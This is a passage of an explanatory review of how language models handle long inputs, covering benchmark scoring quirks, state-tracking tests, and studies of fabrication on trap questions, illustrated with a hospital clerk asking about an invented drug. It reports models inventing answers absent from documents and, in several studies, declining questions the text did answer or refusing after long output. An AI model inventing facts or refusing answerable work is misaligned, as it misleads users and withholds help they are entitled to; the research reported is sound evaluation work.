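| Breadth-first search | 1 million | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 made almost no mistakes on the parents questions at either length, but its score on the searches fell by about 12 points between 256,000 tokens and a million. The network is also larger in the longer test. Customers can't repeat that test through Anthropic's public API because the problems exceed the API's limit of a million tokens.

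The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less reliable because Anthropic took that model's scores from OpenAI and scored its own models under slightly different rules. Anthropic reworded the search question to ask for codes at exactly a given distance, whereas the original wording could also mean codes up to that distance. It also gave full marks for an empty answer when no code fits, whereas the published formula gives that answer zero.

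Giving full marks for correct empty answers is fair, for the same reason it is on trap questions, but it can also give points to a model that has broken down. In tests by Yen and colleagues, four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored zero on retrieving planted facts at 128,000 tokens. On GraphWalks at that length, all four scored exactly 29.0%, more than any of them had scored at 64,000. They most likely produced no usable answers and got credit wherever the correct answer was empty.

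MRCR's rule about the random string can mislead in the opposite direction. Qwen3.5-35B found 98.2% of planted facts at 8,000 tokens but scored zero on MRCR at every length. It probably left out the string or ran out of room before finishing its answer, since a model that good at recall should have earned some credit. Scores like these are a reason to read a few of a model's answers before trusting its score curve.

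Developers also change which tests they report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes only ProgramBench in its long-context section. ProgramBench gives a model a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and the model has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic argues that the test is close to practical use and that some attempts fill the whole million-token window. But the card gives one score for attempts of all lengths, so readers can't use it to work out the model's effective context length.

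Mai and Attia built the HELM Long Context leaderboard to make results from different companies comparable. They ran the same five tasks on ten models, with 100 inputs per task. The tasks included questions about novels with the main characters' names changed, so that models could not rely on their memory of the books. The models had context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, but inputs were limited to 128,000. That limit counted words separated by spaces, so the longest inputs were about 170,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. The 512,000-token inputs in *LEAPS* also come to more than 600,000 tokens for many commercial models, because Yen and colleagues counted with Llama 3's tokenizer.

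### Tracking changes and learning patterns

*LEAPS*, which researchers at Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street published in October 2026, tests what planted facts leave out. Half of its 12 datasets involve state tracking. The other half involve *pattern learning*, in which a model studies many past examples and predicts a new one. For most of the datasets, Yen and colleagues also give the score of a naive strategy that hardly uses the input:

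| Dataset | What the model must do | Naive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| *State tracking* | | |
| Cups | Follow balls under cups through many swaps | Random positions |
| Coins | Count coins in piles after additions, removals and swaps | The starting counts |
| Order book | Work out how much a new market order would trade, and at what price | The order's own quantity and price |
| Model development | Give the next useful command in a software project | None |
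| Code tracking | Write out lines of code as they stand after many edits | The original lines, which score zero |
| Commit order | Find two neighbouring code changes in the wrong order | A random pair |
| *Pattern learning* | | |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Estimate the chances of each player's next moves | One-third for each move |
| Chess | Predict a particular player's move in a new position | A random legal move |
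| Review ranking | Rank papers as a simulated conference chair would | The order given |
| Kaggle | Predict a market movement from unlabelled numbers | "No movement" |
| Social media | Predict a market movement from posts | "No movement" |
| Forecasting | Estimate the chance of a real event from news articles | The prediction-market price, or 50% |

In a small version of the cups task, a ball starts under cup 2. Someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 1, so the ball ends under cup 1. The full task has 100 tables with five cups and three balls each, but the question concerns only one table, so about 99 in 100 swaps are irrelevant. Missing a single relevant swap can make the answer wrong.

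In an early version of the coins task, additions and removals were equally likely, so a model could score well with the naive strategy of repeating the starting counts. Yen and colleagues varied the odds from pile to pile to make this strategy less successful.

The evaluation covered 25 open models, with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and 300 samples per dataset, and five commercial models, with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models were nearly perfect on planted facts, but on the cups, coins and order book tasks they were often no better than the naive strategies, and sometimes worse. Many also barely beat the naive strategies on pattern learning, especially in the market and news forecasts.

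The forecasting results are weaker evidence of a problem with long inputs than the results on the cups and coins tasks, which always have an exact answer that a patient person could work out on paper. A prediction-market price already reflects the views of many informed people, so matching it is a respectable result. Market movements may also be nearly unpredictable from the data provided.

Accuracy on some tasks fell by as much as 80% of its initial value as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. To combine datasets with different scales, Yen and colleagues also calculated *z-scores*, which measure how many standard deviations a result is above or below the average of all models and lengths. Higher z-scores are better.

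| Model | State tracking, 8,000 → 128,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 8,000 → 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 → 1.28 | 1.59 → 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 → 1.09 | 0.68 → 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 → 1.00 | 1.05 → 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 → 0.52 | 1.51 → 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 → −0.46 | 0.42 → 0.40 |
| Naive strategies | −0.16 → −0.40 | 0.13 → −0.04 |

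GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost equal scores on state tracking at 8,000 tokens, but their scores differed widely at 128,000. A short test would not have shown which of them handles long inputs best. On pattern learning, longer contexts lowered scores less, and GPT-5.6 Terra even improved, as a model should when it has more examples to learn from.

The naive strategies also scored lower on longer inputs, so part of the drop in scores comes from the tasks themselves getting harder. In the commit-order task, for example, a random guess is right one time in 10 with 11 code changes and one time in 100 with 101.

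Recall was steady in the stronger open models but not in all of them. Gemma 4 31B went from 100% at 8,000 tokens to 99.1% at 128,000. Llama 3.1 70B, whose effective length An and colleagues had put at about 64,000 tokens, fell from 97.9% at that length to 37.8% at 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, some open models could not fit both the input and the space reserved for reasoning in their context windows, so their scores at that length reflect a hard limit, not gradual degradation.

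Models that write out long chains of thought often did worse than the base models they were built from. In one cups example, a Qwen model wrote out the swaps one by one and reached its token limit at swap 817. In a market example, gpt-oss-120b found that the answer matched the last number in two cases, treated this as a general rule and did not use the rest of the data. Doubling the reasoning limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens did not generally improve results further.

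The order of events made surprisingly little difference. When Yen and colleagues listed the market orders from last to first, scores mostly changed by less than three points. This suggests that the models were not updating a running state as they read.

*LEAPS* is a poor guide to the best that a current product can do. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, although a short program would solve the cups task exactly. They argue that many real records are too loosely structured for a program, which is true of a consultant's notes but less so of a table of doses. They ran the commercial models at medium reasoning effort and on only 50 samples per dataset, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about seven points. They did not test any GPT-6 model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones in the table.

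### What makes a long input hard to search

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) held the input at about 128,000 tokens and changed the question or the arrangement of the text. Its test, PredicateLongBench, uses long lists of random, word-like strings. One task is to find five neighbouring words that are in alphabetical order. The table gives the percentage correct at high reasoning effort, with 100 examples per task.

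| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five neighbouring words that each contain given letters | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Find five neighbouring words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run of words in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find five in order, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find five in order, with the eight near-misses grouped near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

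Opus 4.6 gave no wrong answers to the task in the top row, but refused to answer 13 times. Comparing neighbouring words was harder for GPT-5.4 and Gemini than checking each word separately. Finding the longest run was much harder still, because a model has to keep track of the best candidate so far and can't stop at the first good one.

The near-misses were runs of five words with one pair in the wrong order. Accuracy fell almost to zero when eight of them were scattered through the list, but recovered completely when they were close to the correct run. The words and the length were much the same in both cases, so neither the near-misses nor the length was enough to cause the failure. The models failed when they had to find and check similar candidates far apart in a long text.

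Accuracy depends on the number of items in the context as well as the number of tokens. When Jain and Velingker fit 60,000 words instead of 26,000 into 128,000 tokens by choosing shorter ones, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. A page of laboratory results may therefore be harder to search than a page of prose with the same number of tokens.

Most failures occurred when a model reached its output limit, normally 16,000 tokens. Wrong answers never began with the right word, so the models had failed to find the run rather than copied it badly. Increasing the limit to 128,000 tokens raised GPT-5.4's score on the basic alphabetical task from 62% to 92%, whereas the open models in *LEAPS* stopped improving at 16,000 tokens. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that some commercial models could do better on long inputs with a higher limit. Opus 4.6 benefited less. With a limit of 64,000 tokens on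 five questions where it had previously run out, it either ran out again or refused to answer after producing at least 50,000 tokens.

Scattered near-misses lowered scores less in lists of words from real documents. Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 6% to 11%. Grouping the near-misses still helped, raising the three scores to 93%, 68% and 56%. The hospital record has the harder, scattered arrangement, with similar dose entries many pages apart, so the clerk has another reason to collect the ostravidine entries before asking about the current dose.

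## Experiments on fabrication in long documents

Benchmark scores on long inputs fall mostly because models miss or mishandle something in the text. Fabrication is a separate failure, in which a model invents something the text does not contain, such as a blood level that the laboratory never measured. Researchers measure it by asking trap questions, which the text does not answer, about documents of different lengths. Their results conflict. In the largest study, most open models fabricated more as documents grew, some of them far more. In a July 2026 experiment, five models fabricated nothing at any length, but they declined to answer questions that the text did answer more often as documents grew.

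### Documents built from a list of facts

Trap questions about a real document are laborious to write, because someone has to check all of it to be sure that the answer is missing. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this by generating the documents from the answers. Roig's method, RIKER, has four steps:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts. The database also records what each document leaves out.
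2. Templates turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, with varied wording and section order. No language model writes any of the text. The same people recur, so an agent who closes a lease may also have a staff evaluation.
3. The program generates questions from the database, including questions about things that appear in none of the documents.
4. It compares each reply with the database.

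Suppose the database contains a lease to Mara Voss at $4,200 a month with no pet clause. It also contains a reserved name, Tobias Renn, that appears in none of the documents.

| Type of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | What is Mara Voss's monthly rent? | $4,200 |
| Facts from several documents | How many leases does her landlord have? | The number in the database |
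| Absent field | What is the pet deposit on her lease? | Not applicable |
| Nonexistent entity | What is Tobias Renn's monthly rent? | Unknown |

The last two types are trap questions. Because the answer key is created first, scoring doesn't need a human or a second language model as judge. A new random seed also produces documents and questions that a model can't have seen in training. When Roig generated four sets of documents of the same size, the overall scores of the two best models varied by only 1.5 points.

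RIKER's documents are cleaner than most real ones. They have no scanning errors, contradictions or specialist jargon, all of which a medical record may contain. RIKER also counts any specific answer to a trap question as a fabrication, even if the model made a retrieval error by copying a real figure from someone else's lease.

### Fabrication rates up to 200,000 tokens

Roig's larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, appeared in March 2026. It covered 35 open models and used 172 billion tokens in more than 4,000 runs. Roig tested each model at four *temperatures*, settings that control how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across the four temperatures, as a percentage of trap questions. The last row is calculated from the study's figures.

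| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 43.1 | 34.4 | Not tested |
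| Median of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.3 | 22.1 | 41.0 |

The lowest fabrication rate was GLM 4.5's 1.19% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, seven of the 35 models had rates below 10%. At 128,000 tokens, five of the 26 models tested were below 10%, and at 200,000 tokens, all 11 were above it.

Those counts exaggerate the effect of length, because the set of models changed. Four of the five models below 10% at 128,000 tokens did not support 200,000, so Roig could not test them at that length. The fifth, Qwen3 Next, rose just above the threshold, to 10.25%. The 11 models tested at all three lengths give a fairer comparison. Their median rate barely changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, although Qwen3 4B's rate rose by less than a percentage point.

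GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose tenfold, and its accuracy on facts from single documents fell from 95% to 58%. Models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly on long inputs, but GLM 4.6 did this in less than 5% of its answers at 200,000 tokens, so repetition can't explain the result. Roig's first study found the same sharp decline, with a fabrication rate of 78.6%.

As documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose in 19 models and fell in seven. MiniMax M2's rose by only 0.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 Small fabricated less in the longer documents, but they also found fewer of the facts the documents contained, so they may simply have answered "unknown" more often. Granite's rate also fell in the first study, but Llama's rose from 62.5% to 71.3%, so Llama's improvement may not be real.

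A model's skill at finding facts does not predict how often it fabricates. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91% and 90% of questions about single documents correctly. Their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5% respectively, a difference that a recall benchmark would not measure.

The study has several limitations. Roig works for Kamiwaza, an enterprise AI company with a commercial interest in how businesses use these models. The study included no closed models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Its best-case rates understate fabrication because they assume the best temperature setting, which a customer wouldn't know, although temperature usually made little difference. The software that runs a model can matter more than temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14.4% of trap questions on one type of server and 6.4% on another, which Roig attributes to different software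 versions.

Roig's first study also did not isolate length, because the shortest set had 110 documents and the longest had 637. More documents mean more names and amounts that a model could confuse with the ones in a trap question.

### One model, three fabrication rates

In the first study, Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate appeared lower in longer documents: 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. But in the March study, its rate at 32,000 tokens was 7.04%.

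The first figure came from a very small test. The 32,000-token set had 110 questions, about a tenth of them traps, and each model answered every question eight times. The published rates are consistent with 11 trap questions, which would mean 88 answers per model, 36 of them wrong for Qwen3 Next. Failing just one of those questions all eight times would add nine percentage points to a model's rate. Repeating the questions shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't add new questions to the sample.

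Roig says the 40.9% result most likely reflects a limitation of the test. A follow-up with 600 trap questions gave a rate of 19.9%. The paper describes it as a 128,000-token test, but the token totals average about 27,500 per question, which is consistent with the 32,000-token documents.

Sample size therefore explains much of the difference, but not the gap between 19.9% and 7.04%. The March study used different questions and reported the best of four temperatures, while the first study used only one temperature. Llama 3.1 70B's rate rose instead, from 38.8% in the follow-up to 49.5% in March. One author's method gave results more than ten points apart for the same model, so a gap of a few points between models in different studies is very weak evidence that the models differ.

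### Fabrication with one visit and with a full history

In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) found the same tendency in closed models answering medical questions. They used a language model to turn the de-identified hospital records of 385 patients into conversations between doctor and patient, then asked 1,500 questions about laboratory results and medicines that the conversations never mentioned. The models received either the patient's last visit alone, the full history or a tabular summary of all the visits. The table shows how often each model failed to abstain.

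| Model | Last visit only (%) | Full history (%) | Condensed table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 25.3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.7 | 29.9 | 44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.5 | 30.2 | 34 |

All four models did worse with the full history than with one visit. Some of the answers scored as failures were wordy abstentions that the scoring program did not recognise. A more lenient count reduced the average gap from 16 points to 9.

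The condensed table produced the most failures, so the amount of text can't be the only cause. A table packed with dates and values may contain more plausible wrong answers. The conversations are tidier than real notes, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to real clinical conversations.

Giving the models less of the patient's record would reduce the number of invented blood levels, but the models would also miss most of the real ones. With only the last visit, they answered 12% to 16% of the questions about laboratory values correctly, compared with 78% to 84% with the full history.

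### No fabrications in the Book of Veyra

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer models on much longer documents. A program generated the Book of Veyra, an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures. Eliav cut it to six lengths and presented each in four formats: plain text, prose, tables and Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists). The lengths are approximate because the token count depends on the format. The longest version has 374,000 tokens in plain text and 512,000 as tables.

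Some questions asked for a fact in the text. Others were traps that asked for a detail the text never gives about a real entry, much like RIKER's absent fields. A third type stated something false, such as the wrong width for a star, and asked whether it was right. The correct response was to reject the false statement.

The first percentage in each table cell is the fabrication rate on trap questions, and the second is the share of false statements on which the model declined to answer.

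| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 / 15 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 58 | 0 / 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 35 | 0 / 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 70 | 0 / 90 | – | – |
| Qwen 27B | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 36 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 0 / 4 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 15 | – | – |

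None of the 5,760 answers to trap questions contained a fabrication. The models agreed with false statements at most 8.3% of the time for any combination of model, length and format. But they increasingly declined to judge such statements, even though the text contained the correct figure.

Eliav acknowledges that the zeros alone can't distinguish a model that checks the text from one that declines automatically. The questions with real answers help separate the two. At the longest setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash found between 93% and 100% of the facts, depending on the format, and still invented nothing, which is good evidence that it could tell present facts from absent ones. The evidence is less clear for Claude Sonnet 5, which found only 67% of the facts in the longest Markdown version. About three-quarters of its wrong answers there said there was not enough information, so some of its correct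 abstentions on trap questions may have come from a general tendency not to answer.

The effective sample is smaller than 5,760 because each length had only 20 different trap questions, which Eliav repeated three times in each of the four formats. Even with zero failures on 20 questions, the true failure rate at that length could be several per cent.

Progress in closed models alone does not explain the difference from RIKER, because the two open Qwen models also invented nothing at up to 128,000 tokens. In the March study, Qwen3 30B fabricated on 35% of trap questions at that length. The Qwen models may be from different generations. The questions also differed, since the Book of Veyra test never asked about nonexistent entities. Neither study ran the other's questions on its own models, so the cause is still unknown.

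### The cost of telling a model not to invent

Developers often try to prevent fabrication with an instruction such as "don't make it up". Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured the downsides of this instruction. They condensed *La Comédie humaine*, Balzac's long series of novels and stories, to different lengths and inserted invented facts about the characters. Models then answered 30 questions about each version. Some questions asked for an inserted fact, some required an inference and some were traps.

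The plain prompt included an instruction to infer the most logical answer if the text did not state one. The strict prompt also included an instruction to answer that the information was not mentioned if the text neither stated nor implied it, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each model's longest input, first with the plain prompt and then with the strict one.

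| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Stated facts | Inferences | Trap questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 87 |

Only GPT-5 mini changed much under the strict prompt, which made it fabricate less but also reject many facts that were in the text. These wrong rejections became more common as the input grew longer. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-5 mini gained 16 points on trap questions and lost 6 on stated facts. At its longest input, the gain and the loss were both 17 points.

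Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many questions have no answer. Suppose the clerk asks 100 questions about a 272,000-token record, and ten have no answer. At GPT-5 mini's rates for stated facts and trap questions, the plain prompt would give about ten wrong or missing answers and three fabrications, while the strict prompt would give about 25 wrong or missing answers and one fabrication. The strict prompt would be worthwhile only if a fabrication were at least about nine times as harmful as a wrong or missing answer. That threshold would be lower if many of the plain prompt's errors were wrong doses rather than missing ones, but the published scores do not separate the two.

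A good score on trap questions can also be misleading, because a model that answered "not mentioned" to everything would score 100%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this problem *faithfulness masking*. In one of their tests, where the facts were clustered around the middle of the text, the strict prompt raised GPT-5 mini's score on trap questions from 80% to 100%, but its scores on stated facts and inferences both fell from 60% to zero. Each score comes from a single quiz, so the exact figures mean little, but the result illustrates why a test needs answerable questions alongside the traps.

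Longer inputs did little to increase fabrication in this experiment. With the plain prompt, each model's score on trap questions at its longest input was within about five points of its average over all lengths. GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 59 of the 60 grades they reviewed.

### Errors near the end of long summaries

Long answers create a further risk. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarise texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into claims and used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each one.

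For three of the four models, the end of the summary was usually the part least supported by the source. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 8,000-token articles, the average support score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, showed no consistent decline. The drop was steeper in longer summaries, but the length of the source made little difference. These inputs are very short by current standards, and the experiment does not test summaries of something like a 300-page record.

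Summaries written by people also dipped in the middle but recovered by the end, so the decline isn't just a feature of summaries in general. Yang and colleagues found that Llama's attention shifted towards its own earlier output as the summary grew, while Mistral's did not. This is only a correlation across two models, but it suggests a plausible cause, since a model that relies on its own summary can build on its own mistakes.

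Summarising the source in sections and then merging the results largely removed the problem. With 7,000-token articles, it raised the score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. If the clerk needs a long summary of the record, it is safer to request it in parts and to check the final pages most closely.

### Answers from memory instead of the document

A model can also contradict a document because it learned a different answer in training. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, tested whether this happens more often in long inputs. For each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they collected 300 questions that the model always answered the same way from memory. They then supplied a passage that gave either that answer or a different one, and added increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

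Both models followed the passage less reliably when it conflicted with their memory. As the irrelevant text grew, they gave the remembered answer more often, especially Llama, which Fu and colleagues tested at up to about 120,000 tokens. Llama's accuracy was up to 10 points lower with conflicting passages than with agreeing ones. Because the passage and question stayed the same at every length, this experiment isolates the effect of added text better than RIKER does, although both models are now old.

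Making a model rely more on the document can also introduce errors. Fu and colleagues also tried STRING, a method that gives distant tokens smaller position numbers, which are more common in training. It helped when the document contained the right answer, but when the document was irrelevant and the model could answer correctly without it, STRING made the model more likely to take a wrong answer from the text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar problem with training data. When all the synthetic long-text exercises were questions about supplied documents, the model learned to rely on such documents too heavily, which is risky when a search returns irrelevant pages.

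The clerk is usually safer with a model that relies too much on the record than with one that relies too much on memory, because the latter may replace an unusual dose with the textbook one. This risk is probably lower for ostravidine, because a model that has rarely seen the name has no strong memory of a usual dose.

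## Studies of how often facts and terms appear in training text

A model may answer questions about ostravidine less accurately than questions about aspirin because its training text mentions ostravidine less often. To test this, researchers count how often a term or fact appears in the *training corpus*, the collection of text a model was trained on, and compare the counts with the model's accuracy. The model is usually given no document, so the results apply more to facts it must recall from training, such as the highest safe dose of ostravidine, than to facts in a document it is given, such as the current dose on page 212.

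### How researchers count

Suppose ostravidine treats gout and doctors often call it by the brand name Ostrivex. A researcher wants to know how often the training text links the drug to gout.

| Method | What it counts | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match search | Documents containing "ostravidine" | Documents that say only "Ostrivex" or "the drug" |
| Entity linking | Mentions that software matches to the drug's database entry, under any name | Drugs with no entry, and mentions the software matches wrongly |
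| Co-occurrence | Documents that mention both the drug and gout | Includes documents that don't connect the two |
| Page views | Visits to the drug's Wikipedia article | How much text about the drug exists, and whether it mentions gout |

Exact-match search finds more mentions of an entity if it includes the entity's other names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) adds the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S.", and repeats the count for every saved checkpoint of OLMo-2-13B, a model with public training text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) searches for facts within single sentences, using alternative names and reducing words to their dictionary forms. That search would miss a fact spread over two sentences, such as "Ostrivex is a new drug. It treats gout."

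Counts can differ several-fold depending on the method. *LMEnt* (2025) found 400 million mentions of people, places and things in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, but only 115 million were hyperlinks. Software found the rest by recognising names and working out what words such as "she" referred to. Of the 4.3 million entities with at least one link, about 23% had exactly one. This percentage is based on links rather than facts, so it cannot be used as the singleton rate in Kalai and colleagues' bound.

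### Relevant documents and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used entity linking to count the documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. For a question asking which city Dante was born in, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

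Accuracy rose steeply with the number of these relevant documents. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered about 25% correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

The counts were rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant and 40% were not useful. Ten documents counted as relevant might therefore include only three or four that give the answer.

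Counts of the question entity alone, or of the answer entity alone, also predicted accuracy overall, but neither did when the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A model may therefore not know a rare fact about aspirin, even though the name itself is common.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare subjects are simply harder by checking how well people answered them. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, and so did models given the right Wikipedia paragraph. A rare subject therefore seems to make a question little harder when the answer is in the text provided.

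To test cause and effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the first model already did badly on them. This is good evidence that removing a well-covered fact from the corpus keeps a model from learning it, but weaker evidence about the effect of having ten relevant documents rather than one. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for part of the drop.

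More web text may not help much with rare facts, because questions with few relevant documents in one corpus tended to have few in others. Across five corpora, the rankings of questions by number of relevant documents had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but extending the trend for BLOOM implied that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions.

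### Page views and PopQA

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views instead of counting documents. Page views are easy to obtain, even when a developer keeps its training text secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from a database of facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of relationship, such as a person's occupation or a film's director.

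GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. Models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% of those same questions correctly, so greater size helped mainly with popular subjects.

Popularity predicted accuracy only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A correct answer did not always mean that the model had learned the fact, because answers for some relationships were easy to guess. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and "red" is a reasonable answer to many questions about colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high even for obscure subjects.

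A model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on questions about the 4,000 least popular subjects when each question came with one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph. But retrieved paragraphs sometimes caused large models to give wrong answers to questions about popular subjects that they answered correctly without retrieval.

The PopQA and TriviaQA results did not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so they show that models answer questions about rare subjects correctly less often, but not that they hallucinate more.

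### Newer evidence from open models

The training text of the leading commercial models isn't public, so outsiders cannot repeat these counts on them. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on models with open training data, counting how often a thing appeared under all its names and how often each name appeared. For Pythia-12B, both counts predicted accuracy, but the count across all names predicted it better. If that also holds for medicines, a model should answer questions about Ostrivex more accurately when its training text includes passages that call the drug ostravidine, though a rarely used name may still lower accuracy.

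*Anchored Decoding* (2026), which tests a method for reducing copyright risk, provides more direct evidence of false statements. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote short biographies without that method, a smaller share of its claims were correct for people classed as rare or very rare than for well-known people. The measure covers only the claims the model made, so abstention alone can't explain the difference. But asking for a biography encourages a model to write something even when it has learned very little about the person.

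These models are far behind the current leaders. But Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that failures on rare and specialised knowledge have persisted as models have grown, and that researchers still understand these failures poorly.

### Invented citations in four fields

An audit from March 2026 is often relevant to complaints about specialised vocabulary because it compared whole fields. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and mid-sized commercial models for academic papers and checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three databases. The share that the audit classified as hallucinated was:

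| Field | Hallucinated citations (%) |
|---|---|
| Language technology and AI | 26.6 |
| Biomedicine | 39.4 |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8 |
| Structural engineering | 50.1 |

Naser attributes the differences to training text. Research on AI is widely available in free preprints and blogs, while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. This explanation is plausible, but the audit did not count training documents in any field.

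The way the study checked citations is another possible explanation. A program scored each citation out of 100 (60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year) and treated anything below 80 as hallucinated. A citation to a real paper could easily fail if it had the right title but an incomplete list of authors and the wrong year. Of the citations treated as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and a separate check using web search found that 71 of 75 citations in that range were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. Naser doesn't give rates by field at the lower threshold, so the gap between engineering and AI could be smaller or larger than it appears.

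The databases may also cover some fields better than others. Naser included one of them, Semantic Scholar, partly for its coverage of computer science and biomedicine, the two fields with the lowest rates. A real engineering paper may have been less likely to produce a match.

The published rates are also hard to reconcile. Models hallucinated 74.1% of citations when Naser asked for recent papers and 55.0% when asked for foundational ones, yet the rate for every field was below 55.0%. The field rates probably include other prompts that supplied a list of papers to choose from, in which case they mix recall with copying.

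Comparisons within a field support the training-text explanation better. All ten models did worse on recent papers than on foundational ones, which have had more time to be cited. The real papers that each model named had a median of at least 359 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in these fields. Linardon and colleagues, whom Naser cites, found similarly that GPT-4o invented 28% to 29% of its citations on less familiar mental disorders and 6% on depression. None of these comparisons used counts of training documents either. A better test would count the documents in an open corpus on each of the 25 or so topics within each field and check whether the rate of invented citations falls as the count rises.

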